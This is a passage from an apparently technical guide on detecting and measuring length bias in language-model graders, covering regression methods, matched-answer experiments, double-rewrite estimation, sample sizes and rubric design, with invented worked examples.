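The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 when the two answers are equally likely to win. Suppose a grader has a $\beta_3$ of 0.004 (an invented value) and the first model's answer is 200 tokens longer. That adds 0.8 to the left side. The extra length changes the win rate most when the answers are otherwise close. If the first model would otherwise have won 50% of the time, it now wins 69%, and if it would have won 90%, it now wins 95%.

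The pair term keeps the regression from attributing a stronger model's wins to the length of its answers. If one model usually beats another and also writes more, part of its success belongs in $\beta_1$. The grader terms allow a person and a model to have different length preferences. Dubois and colleagues assume that the graders' values of $\beta_3$ come from a common bell curve, whose centre is the average preference for length and whose width is how much graders differ. This helps estimate the preferences of graders who have made few comparisons, because the estimates can also use data from other graders.

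To decide whether length matters, an evaluator would fit the equation with and without the length term and check which version better predicts comparisons left out of the fitting. The method also gives a range of plausible values for each $\beta_3$. If that range includes zero, the data haven't established a preference. For pointwise grades, the equation needs a small change, because moving from 5 to 6 may not mean the same as moving from 9 to 10. It then predicts a position on a hidden continuous scale, which estimated cut-off points divide into the grades from 1 to 10.

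All the data in *Skewed Score* are simulated. In its length example, an imaginary researcher and her model grader compare answers from three models, and the grader favours longer ones. The example demonstrates the method but isn't evidence about any real grader.

With real data, $\beta_3$ would include credit for any useful content that made an answer longer, because the equation adjusts for which models wrote the answers but has no term for the quality of each answer. It would therefore go too far to interpret the positive $\beta_3$ as a preference for longer answers irrespective of their quality, as Dubois and colleagues do. Comparing the researcher's own $\beta_3$ with her grader's is more informative. If hers is 0.002 and the grader's is 0.004, both may be responding to content, and only the difference needs explaining.

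The coefficient on length can also be negative. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulates customers complaining to AI service agents, with GPT-5 scoring how justly each agent treated the customer. The researchers regressed those scores on the logarithm of response length, so going from 50 words to 100 counts the same as going from 200 to 400, and included a separate term for each agent and each scenario. Longer responses scored lower on all three dimensions of justice.

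The researchers conclude that the grader doesn't score complaint handling higher just because a response is longer. That is a reasonable reading, but the regression can't rule out a small bonus for length that another factor outweighs. For example, an agent might write more when a conversation is going badly, which would lower the scores of long responses even if the grader rewarded length.

### Adding human grades

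Human grades can supply the missing measure of quality. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained people scored each answer on six dimensions, including helpfulness, completeness and conciseness. The same nine models also graded the answers. The study mainly tested whether models favour their own answers, and it included length as a check on the results.

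In simplified form, the regression is

$$\text{model's score} = \text{model's leniency} + \beta \cdot \text{human score} + \gamma \cdot \text{own answer} + \theta \cdot \text{length}$$

The full version also has terms for the dimension and for answers by related models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured length relative to the other answers to the same prompt, so a 300-word answer counts as long only if the others were mostly shorter.

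When the regression left out the human scores, longer answers got higher grades on all six dimensions, even conciseness. Adding the human scores effectively removed the association. The graders scored long answers higher by about as much as the human scores would predict.

Like Saito and colleagues' measure, this regression can't detect a bias that graders share with people. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people and graders have the same preferences about length.

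It is also slightly surprising that the association disappeared so completely after adjusting for the human scores. Agreement between the human raters averaged only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. If the human scores are a noisy measure of quality, adjusting for them should leave some quality unaccounted for, and longer answers should still have a small advantage even with an unbiased grader. A preference for length shared by the raters and the graders would explain why they didn't. The graders' high scores might also explain it, since most of their averages were between 0.90 and 1.0, which leaves little variation for length to account for.

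*DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about code, uses a more direct method. It subtracts the human score from the model graders' score and correlates the difference with length. The correlation was +0.179, so length accounted for about 3% of the variation in the difference. On average, the graders scored answers under 100 words 4.85 points lower than people did, and answers of 100 to 300 words 1.16 points lower.

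Within each of those two groups, the correlation between the graders' scores and the human ones was above 0.98. An evaluator who looked only at that figure would think the graders could replace people almost perfectly and would miss that they scored short answers more harshly. Length may not be the cause, since the short answers may have differed from the others in other ways, but the harsher scoring still matters to anyone using these graders to compare a short answer with a medium one.

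*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) checks how much of the agreement between graders and people remains after removing what length can account for. The measure is a partial correlation. If $r_{HG}$ is the correlation between human and grader scores, and $r_{HL}$ and $r_{GL}$ are their correlations with length, it is

$$r_{HG \cdot L} = \frac{r_{HG} - r_{HL}\, r_{GL}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{HL}^2)(1-r_{GL}^2)}}$$

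In an invented example, human and grader scores correlate at 0.6, human scores correlate with length at 0.3, and grader scores correlate with length at 0.5. Controlling for length lowers the correlation between the scores to 0.54. Length would then account for a little of the agreement, but the drop might only mean that people and the grader both noticed that longer answers contained more. The researchers therefore treat the comparison as a robustness check and make no causal claim.

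### The accuracy gap

For pairwise grading, a simpler measure needs no regression. The evaluator takes pairs in which one answer is known to be better, usually because people preferred it, and splits them by whether that answer is the longer or the shorter of the two. The accuracy gap is

$$G = \text{Acc}(\text{correct answer is longer}) - \text{Acc}(\text{correct answer is shorter})$$

A positive gap means the grader is more accurate when the longer answer is the right one than when the shorter answer is, and a negative gap means the reverse. A grader that always picks the longer answer has a gap of 100 points, and one that guesses at random has a gap of about zero. Saito and colleagues' measure of bias is the same quantity, calculated from error rates instead of accuracies.

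Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter in 40. The grader agreed with them on 51 of the 60 (85%) and 22 of the 40 (55%). Its overall accuracy of 73% doesn't show the 30-point gap between the two groups. The grader chose the longer answer in 69 pairs, 51 correctly and 18 wrongly, while people chose it in 60.

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, GPT-4o had a gap of 32.9 points on answers to questions about images. The researchers also split the pairs by which answer GPT-4o judged more informative, meaning that it went further beyond a minimal reply. GPT-4o's gap was then 59.0 points, and it fell to 44.6 when they kept only pairs of similar length. Across four graders and two sets of questions, the informativeness gap for pairs of similar length was between 26.0 and 45.5 points. The graders clearly still preferred detail when the answers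 were of similar length, even when the more detailed answer was wrong.

A gap doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because pairs in which the shorter answer is better may be harder to judge. For example, people may have preferred the shorter answer because of a subtle mistake in the longer one, which a grader with no length bias could also miss. On value questions, the "correct" answer is also only the one that people preferred, and they may have preferred it for its stance.

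### When controlling for length removes quality

Controlling for length makes sense when the extra words come from something the evaluator doesn't want to reward. If two chatbots give the same reasons for telling the sister and one takes twice as many words, removing the effect of length makes the comparison fairer. But if an answer is longer because its reasoning is better, the same adjustment removes some of the credit for that reasoning.

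In the family example, an evaluator might lower the score of every long answer by the 0.95 points that the first regression attributes to length. The long clear answers would then fall from 7.8 to 6.85, below the 7.4 of the short clear ones, even though the extra length adds useful advice.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing length bias from reward models, but questions whether the correlation between length and preference should be zero. People often prefer thorough explanations, and some users ask for them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a better target for maths questions, where a correct answer can be short or long. Under that target, length shouldn't change the score when correctness stays the same, so long answers can still score higher on average if they are more often right.

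For value questions, reasoning quality would have to replace correctness, and it is much harder to measure. Human ratings of reasoning could work as the measure, provided the raters weren't influenced by length themselves.

If nearly every good answer in a dataset is long and nearly every weak one is short, regression cannot show whether the grader is responding to length or quality.

An evaluator should therefore count the answers in each group before fitting a model. In the family example, the estimates depend on the 20 short unclear answers and the 20 long clear ones. Without them, the evaluator would have only the short clear answers, scoring 7.4, and the long unclear ones, scoring 6.6. The 0.8-point difference could come from stance, length or both, and the evaluator would have to write short unclear answers and long clear ones to find out.

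## Testing a grader with matched answers

An evaluator who has to write the missing answers anyway can write a full set of matched answers and run an experiment. Matched answers are versions of one answer that differ in a single chosen feature. Varying both length and clarity of stance gives four versions for each question: short and clear, short and unclear, long and clear, and long and unclear. Half of the clear answers are then short and half are long, whereas the clear answers among the 200 collected were mostly short.

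### Writing the four versions

The questions should be ones on which a sensible person could take either side. Radharapu and colleagues found that graders can favour one side, so a grader that favours telling the sister might give a clear "tell her" extra credit just for taking that side. If the evaluator tosses a coin for each question to decide which side the clear versions take, that credit should roughly cancel out.

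The original four answers about the sister aren't matched. The two short ones give different reasons, and both 300-word answers add material. A matched partner for the short clear answer keeps its reasons and drops the recommendation:

> It's hard to decide whether to tell her, and it matters whether the debts are real. She shares a home and probably a bank account with him, so she could lose money through decisions she had no part in. Some people would first give him a few days to tell her himself. He may resent you if you tell her. Her right to know and his comfort both matter.

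This unclear answer has 68 words, and the clear one has 64. But the clear answer also judges that her right to know matters more than his comfort, and an answer that takes no side can't include that judgment. Any credit for a clear stance will therefore include some credit for weighing the reasons. The comparison of long and short answers doesn't have this problem, because both unclear versions lack the judgment.

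There are three ways to make the long versions, and they test different things:

| Method | Sentence added to the clear answer | What a higher grade would show |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Money is a sensitive subject in many families. | The grader rewards extra words |
| Restatement | Put another way, debts she has never heard of could still cost her. | The grader rewards repeating a reason |
| New consideration | If she signed for any of the loans, the lender could pursue her. | The grader rewards extra content, extra words or both |

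The four main versions should use either padding or restatement, because only those keep the reasons the same. New considerations should go in additional versions of the same length as the padded ones. If padding raised the grade by 0.1 points and new considerations raised it by 0.6 (both figures are invented), about 0.5 points would be credit for content.

If the long clear version repeats the recommendation, its stance becomes easier to find than the short version's, and the two no longer differ only in length. The writer should therefore repeat only the reasons.

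*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a prompt that an evaluator could adapt. It tells GPT-4o to make a text about 50% longer with redundant phrasing, elaboration and examples that restate existing points, without adding new facts, arguments or conclusions. Because this combines padding with restatement, an evaluator couldn't tell which of them a grader rewards. A vivid example can also work as a new argument. The study lengthened only the worse answer in each pair, so it tested whether extra words help a bad answer but not whether they help a good one.

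Before any grading, two people who don't know the purpose of the test should list the reasons in each version and try to state its recommendation in one sentence. Their lists should match across all four versions, and they should find the same recommendation in both clear versions and none in the unclear ones. If a version keeps failing this check, it is best to drop the whole question, because dropping only that version would unbalance the design.

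### Why a rewrite changes more than its target

Writing 400 answers by hand takes a long time, so most evaluators will ask a language model to lengthen or shorten a draft. The results need checking because the model can change the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, and the models changed the meaning significantly even when told to fix only the grammar. One student wrote that the benefits don't outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America isn't ready for the cars. Claude Haiku's version removes "perhaps" and says that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, which is a reason to think America is ready, but it still concludes that America isn't.

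Models may also make a stance less clear. In the same study, 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may already have had weaker opinions. Still, evaluators should worry that a model asked to lengthen "I would tell her" will make the answer less definite.

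Rewriting can also improve a text by accident. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared two rewritten versions of each answer, because both should share any such improvement. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) sets out this method formally and tests how well it works.

Suppose the original answer $y$ is long. The model first shortens it, then lengthens the shortened version. The evaluator ignores the original and compares the two rewrites. Write $\text{Re}(y, \text{short})$ for the shortened version and $R$ for the score. The effect of length on this answer is

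$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,\text{short}),\text{long})\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,\text{short})\big)$$

For an answer that starts out short, the order is reversed:

$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(y,\text{long})\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,\text{long}),\text{short})\big)$$

The average of $\delta$ over all the answers estimates the effect of length.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews starting with a vowel. One misspelled review beginning with "It" scored −7.6 from a reward model. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing only these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with "It", the spelling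 stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the error from using a single rewrite grew as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

An example from their length tests shows the same problem. An uncapitalised answer about the history of shooting games scored 0.117. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and GPT-4o's shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. Comparing the longer rewrite with the original puts the effect of length at 0.038, but comparing it with the shortened version puts the effect at only 0.007. Most of the apparent gain probably came from tidier writing, though the shortened version may also have kept some useful content from the longer one.

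Across several leading reward models, simply comparing the scores of long and short answers gave much larger length effects than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That is plausible for studies that only correlated length with score. It can't explain the padding results for model graders described earlier, because those came from altered answers. However, those tests compared originals with single rewrites, so they could have a smaller version of the same error.

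RATE assumes that the model makes the same accidental changes whether it shortens or lengthens an answer, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of length. The first assumption is doubtful here, because shortening tends to lose reasons and lengthening tends to add them. RATE removes the effect of habits that the rewriter always has, such as fixing typos, but people still have to check whether a rewrite dropped or added reasons.

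A clear stance also needs a suitable question. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a neutral question about folding clothes more negative, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". Asking for a firm stance on an unsuitable question could produce something equally odd.

The same model should rewrite all four versions the same number of times, so that an original is never compared with a rewrite. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60, so this is affordable.

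### Running the grader

In pointwise grading, the grader should see each version in a fresh conversation, with the calls in random order, so that it can't compare versions. Grading four versions of the answer to each of 100 questions three times takes 1,200 calls. Pairwise grading also takes 1,200 calls to compare every pair of versions once in each order.

Repeated grading is necessary because graders often judge the same answers differently from one run to the next. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent of the three graders tested on MT-Bench, yet it gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Averaging the runs reduces this noise, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* uses the average of three gradings as each answer's score. But averaging does not remove bias. As *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out, if a grader favors whichever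 answer comes first, averaging gives a more precise estimate of the wrong result.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies, when models answer test questions. In his example, a model that is right 60% of the time on a question becomes right every time, and one that is right 40% of the time becomes wrong every time. This removes the variation within a question but increases the variation between questions. The same could happen to a grader choosing between two close answers.

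The test should also include comparisons whose correct result is known in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. For the family question, the evaluator could write two short, clear answers that give the same reasons. If the evaluator does this for all 100 questions and one set of answers scores consistently higher, something other than length or stance is affecting the grades.

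A second check is whether the grader responds to content at all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubric grading (not the similarly titled paper by Zheng and colleagues), reversed the content of answers, which should have flipped the verdict, but it flipped in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Ambiguous rubrics or badly made reversals may explain some of the failures. Even so, a grader that rarely changes its verdict when an answer is reversed may show no length effect because it responds to little in the answers.

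*Judging the Judges* used padded and truncated answers together because a grader that ignored both length and quality would get a perfect padding score of zero, but would pick the complete answer over the truncated one only half the time.

### The results for 100 questions

Suppose the evaluator writes all four versions for 100 questions, lengthens by restatement, and gets the same averages as before. All the grades are invented:

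| | Short | Long | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stance | 7.4 | 7.8 | +0.4 |
| Unclear stance | 5.1 | 6.6 | +1.5 |

Long answers now average 7.2 overall and short ones 6.25. This difference of 0.95 has the same sign as the effects in the table, whereas the collected answers gave a misleading difference of −0.10.

The interaction is the effect of length for clear answers minus its effect for unclear ones, or 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1. The negative number means that short answers lose fewer points when the stance is clear, 0.4 instead of 1.5. It doesn't mean that the grader rewards brevity, which would require the effect for clear answers to be negative.

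The analysis should compare versions of the same question. For each question, the evaluator subtracts the grade of the short clear answer from that of the long clear one, which gives 100 differences. If their average is $\bar d$ and their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) is $s$, the 95% interval is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.4 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{2.0}{\sqrt{100}}$$

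with $s$ at an invented 2.0. The interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.79, so the data barely rule out no effect, and they are also consistent with an effect twice as large as the estimate. For the unclear answers, the same standard deviation gives 1.11 to 1.89.

Pairing narrows the interval here. Suppose the grades for each version also have a standard deviation of 2.0, and those for the long and short versions correlate at 0.5. Treating them as two separate groups of 100 would widen the interval to between −0.15 and 0.95, which includes zero. At that correlation, pairing halves the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Miller's example of a 0.5 correlation gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.

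Counting three gradings of 100 questions as 300 independent results makes the interval too narrow. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Averaging the repeated gradings before computing the differences avoids the problem. For more complicated analyses, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, keeping all versions of each question together.

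The interaction is harder to measure than either length effect because it is a difference between two differences. If the two effects vary independently across questions, the interaction's standard deviation is about 2.83, and its interval of −1.65 to −0.55 is wide but well below zero.

### How many questions to use

The evaluator should choose the number of questions before the test, based on the smallest effect that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$, meaning that the 95% interval excludes zero, the number needed is roughly

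$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With $s$ at 2.0, detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 784 questions, and detecting an effect of 0.4 takes 196. With 100 questions, an evaluator would detect a true effect of 0.4 about half the time, so the invented result was somewhat lucky. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 would take about 1,568 questions if the two length effects vary independently.

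More gradings reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose grading noise still accounts for a quarter of the variance in the differences after three gradings. Doubling to six gradings would reduce the number of questions from 784 to 686. Even with unlimited gradings, the test would need 588 questions, because the rest of the variance comes from real differences between questions.

To claim that length has no effect, the evaluator should decide in advance what effect is too small to matter, such as 0.3 points either way, and check that the whole interval falls inside those bounds. An interval that merely includes zero isn't enough. Fitting the interval inside the 0.3-point bounds would take 171 questions, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

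Testing many graders also increases the risk of a false positive. Five graders, three ways of lengthening and two stances give 30 length effects, and one or two of them would probably look significant by chance even if none were real. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, corrects for every comparison it runs, including any that a researcher might leave out of the report. Its sample-size calculator assumes pass-or-fail scores, so it can't be used directly for grades from 1 to 10.

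### Adding human readers

People may also prefer longer answers, so even a precisely measured length effect doesn't show that the grader is wrong. The evaluator can have people rate the same versions and subtract their length effect from the grader's. In an invented example, the grader adds 0.4 points for length when the stance is clear and 1.5 when it isn't, while people add 0.3 and 0.5. The grader's excess is then 0.1 points for clear answers and 1 point for unclear ones. Each person should see only one version of the answer to each question, because seeing several would reveal the purpose of the test.

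People are an imperfect standard too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of models' explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether experts are harder to impress. Sixteen US contracts professors answered 40 questions of the kind students ask in office hours, such as why courts disfavour punitive damages in contract cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool with access to the professors' casebook, answered the same questions. The professors then made 2,918 blinded comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student. They chose the model's answer in 75% of the comparisons between a model and a professor.

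To keep the models from winning just by writing more, the researchers told them to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, and up to 155 only if the question required it. They based these limits on sample answers that the professors had written. Length still predicted the winner better than the other six text features in a regression. Those features included structure, legal references, confident tone and ease of reading. The coefficient for length was 0.634 on the log-odds scale. Because the features were standardised, this means an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 65% of the time against an otherwise equal one.

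No other feature had a significant positive coefficient. Answers rated easier to read by a standard formula lost more often, as did answers with more questions and guiding phrases for the student. A confident tone made no detectable difference.

Salinas and colleagues then used the regression to predict, from these features alone, how often the models would beat the professors. The models won more often than predicted, especially where the features favoured them least. Length and style therefore explained only part of the preference, though they give no single figure for how much. The researchers think better content plausibly accounts for the rest, but better polish could also have helped the models, because the professors were supposed to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and the features don't measure grammar or fluency.

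Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that the length coefficient isn't a causal effect. They didn't lengthen any answers to test the effect, and a 100-word explanation of a legal doctrine often contains a point that a 50-word one leaves out. The policy questions mostly asked for the reasons behind a rule, so the study doesn't show how the professors would have judged a clear recommendation. But it shows that length can matter to experts even among answers of around 100 words, which is close to the length of the short answers about the sister.

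The researchers tested Llama 4 Maverick as a grader. It agreed with the majority of the professors about as often as the most closely aligned professor did, which supports using it to predict what these professors would prefer. This agreement doesn't show that the grader is free of length bias, because the professors tended to choose longer answers too.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an experiment on length. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal work at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers preferred the higher-quality version in 66.9% of comparisons. The better versions were usually longer. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker version to reverse which version was longer, and returning lawyers judged the new pairs. About 66% of the original preference above chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps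 the best version as much as being shorter hurts it. Since that share is more than half, it implies that the best version won slightly less than half the time when it was shorter.

Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily length bias, since good legal work often needs space for exceptions and details. The regenerated versions may also have gained substance as they got longer. Willingness to take positions was one of the six qualities that separated the levels, but all six changed together, so the results can't show how much the lawyers valued a clear stance.

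### How the test can go wrong

Most failures of the test push the estimated benefit of length in a direction that the evaluator can work out in advance:

| Failure | Estimated benefit of length |
|---|---|
| The short version loses a reason, or the long one gains one | Too high |
| The short version sounds curt | Too high |
| The added text sounds chatty or patronising | Too low |
| The long clear version becomes less definite | Too low for clear answers |
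| Readers recognise the long version as machine-written and dislike it | Too low |
| The grader recognises its own style in the long version and likes it | Too high |
| One grader stands for all graders | Too high or too low |

A loss of definiteness is an especially serious problem because it can produce the same result that the experiment is looking for. Suppose length adds 1.5 points whatever the stance, but lengthening the clear answers makes their recommendations harder to find, which lowers their grades by 1.1 points. The evaluator would then see the same results as in the invented grades, with a gain from length of 0.4 points for the clear answers and 1.5 for the others, and an interaction of −1.1. A clear stance was worth 2.3 points among the short answers, so losing about half of that would be enough to produce this interaction.

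Whether a rewrite is recognisably machine-written matters most with human readers. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students compared legal documents side by side. They preferred the document labelled as human-written 35 times and the one labelled as AI-written 7 times, with no preference in 33 cases. They also tended to prefer the more verbose document, so if the long version were obviously machine-written, a bias against AI text could hide a preference for length. Putting all four versions through the same model makes them about equally recognisable as machine-written.

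An estimate from one grader may be right for that grader but may not apply to others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that a grader agreed with its own earlier verdicts 86% of the time, while different graders agreed with each other 76% of the time. The interval of 0.01 to 0.79 reflects variation between questions but not between graders. Graders differed widely in the padding test, so a small effect could easily have the opposite sign with a second grader. An evaluator who plans to change graders should repeat the whole test with the new one.

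## Writing criteria that score reasoning apart from presentation

If a test with matched answers shows that a grader favours length, replacing the grader may not help, because the preference may come from the rubric. A grader that applies two rubrics correctly can still rank the same answers very differently under each.

### Two rubrics for the family question

The first rubric lists 20 considerations and gives one point for each one that an answer mentions. All the numbers are invented:

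| Considerations | Short clear | Long clear | Short unclear | Long unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the debts are real; the money she could lose | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Letting him tell her first; his resentment; her right to know | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| What counts as proof; how to raise it with him; how to raise it with her; waiting if she is in a crisis | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Honesty; privacy; how little outsiders see of a marriage; whether she would want to know | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
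| Loyalty; her legal liability; a financial adviser; the marriage; any children; why he hid the debts; how she would feel if she learned that you knew | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total out of 20 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 14 |

The long unclear answer gets 70%. The short clear one gets 25%, one point more than the short unclear one. The long clear answer gets 45% because most of its words explain how to do a few things, and the rubric only counts how many things an answer mentions. The rubric has no criterion for whether the answer reaches a decision.

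The second rubric has four criteria, each all or nothing:

| Criterion | Points | Short clear | Long clear | Short unclear | Long unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a position | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a reason that supports it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Meets the strongest contrary consideration | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Says what would change the advice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

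The short clear answer recommends telling her, because she could lose money through decisions she had no part in. It acknowledges that the husband may resent this but puts her right to know first. The condition "once you are sure the debts are real" makes clear when the asker should hold back. On the third criterion, a grader who thinks the strongest objection is the harm to the marriage would withhold the 3 points, leaving 7. Asking for "a serious contrary consideration" instead would avoid disagreement over which objection is strongest.

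The long clear answer contains the same reasoning as the short one and gets the same marks, so its practical advice doesn't raise its score. An evaluator who also cares about usefulness needs another criterion for it. Because the short answer already gets full marks with 64 words, this rubric also can't give a higher score to an answer with better reasoning.

The unclear answers score zero because the other three criteria all refer back to the position. An answer without a position therefore loses all 10 points, even though the position is nominally worth only 2. If that is too harsh, the second criterion could require "a reason, and which way it points". The long unclear answer would then earn 3 points if it presents the sister's liability as a reason to tell her. The short unclear answer would still score zero, since it mentions honesty and privacy without saying what follows from either.

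### Leaving the weights to the grader

A rubric that lists criteria without weights may not determine a winner. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone asking how to get to campus. One answer names two travel options and mentions cost. The other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. Each meets two of the four criteria, so either can win by 0.70 to 0.30, depending on which criteria are weighted more heavily.

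To test how graders handle such conflicts, Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the results for each criterion and a rule for choosing a winner. The rule allowed a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and it explicitly banned counting criteria. With reasoning switched off, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer whichever order the answers appeared in, and that answer always met more criteria.

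The underlying tasks were simple, such as arithmetic, but the same problem could also affect value questions. If a rubric has ten items about considerations and one about stance, a grader that counts items will favour a long, unclear answer, even though nobody decided that coverage matters more. Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But when GPT-6.1 Sol judged actual answers under a rubric with no stated trade-offs, it picked a winner without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

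The evaluator should therefore choose the weights and have a program add up the marks. Asking the grader for an overall mark as well can bring back what the criteria were meant to exclude. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which graders' marks on separate criteria explained from 10% of the variation in their overall verdicts, for one DeepSeek model, to 74%, for GPT-4o-mini. Applying priorities as numerical weights is also more effective than writing them into the prompt. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), numerical weights on six attributes did 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points better than a written rubric based on the same six.

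### Yes/no criteria or an overall mark

Overall marks for single answers are unstable and tend to bunch together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had graders score each answer ten times, and at least one score in five differed from the grader's most common score for that answer. Most scores were near the top of the scale, which produced many ties.

Model graders seem to agree with people more when criteria are yes/no. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), graders' macro-F1 agreement with humans was 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was either met or unmet, and about 0.20 lower when a third verdict allowed partial credit. Part of that gap comes from the measure, since random guessing scores about 0.50 with two balanced categories and 0.33 with three.

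Splitting a rubric into questions doesn't always beat an overall mark, though. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, compared several methods on two sets of student essays, a set of summaries and a set of short texts written from structured data. With four graders, that makes 16 comparisons. The table counts how often each method agreed with human scores better than a single overall mark did:

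| Method | All 16 comparisons | The 8 on essays |
|---|---|---|
| A separate score for each trait | 11 | 7 |
| A checklist of questions | 9 | 3 |
| Extracting the relevant parts, then scoring | 4 | 2 |

The graders were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models, which are now old. For two of the methods, the two Llama models have identical figures on the summaries. This looks like a copying error, so the counts for those methods could be off by one. Even so, checklists did no better than overall marks on essays, the closest of these texts to an argued answer about values.

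### Separate marks and the halo effect

When a grader marks stance, reasoning and concision together, its overall impression of the answer may affect every mark. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Polished prose could then raise the mark for reasoning even when style has its own criterion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises a similar concern, that graders often conflate fluency with relevance.

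*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the effect in 12 graders that scored 977 Brazilian student essays on five skills. The analysis removed the variation explained by essay quality and grader harshness, then correlated what remained in the five marks. The average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across graders. When six cheaper graders marked each skill in a separate call, their median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

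That is a good reason to use separate calls, although the test was exploratory and a weaker halo effect doesn't prove that the marks were more accurate. People show the halo effect too. On two sets of English essays that people and models scored for the same traits, the model graders' median correlations were 0.19 and 0.37, and the trained human raters' ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. Sunkavalli regards it as unresolved whether models show a stronger halo effect than people, because an earlier comparison, which used different essays for each, had suggested that they might.

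Criteria can also interfere with one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared grading each criterion in a separate call with grading the whole rubric in one call. With Qwen3-32B, about 11% of the yes/no verdicts on medical answers changed, as did 28% of the marks on a 0-to-4 scale for scientific answers. Repeating the same grading gave the same result at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of the change. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the order of the criteria also significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of grader and criterion. An evaluator who has to grade all the criteria in one call should at least shuffle them.

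Separate calls won't correct a mistake that graders share. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with and without separate calls, and their main conclusions were the same. On criteria with several levels, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The study also included Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the other models' verdicts repeated its answer, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that a criterion for reasoning works, and the evaluator needs some human labels to check it.

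### Concision and padding

Models are not very good at judging concision. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), model graders and people assessed 24 explanations of software failures. They agreed on 74% to 88% of verdicts about causes and suggested actions, but only about 58% of those about brevity. The people were never unanimous about brevity either. Since a program can count words exactly, the evaluator can report length as a number instead of having the grader judge it.

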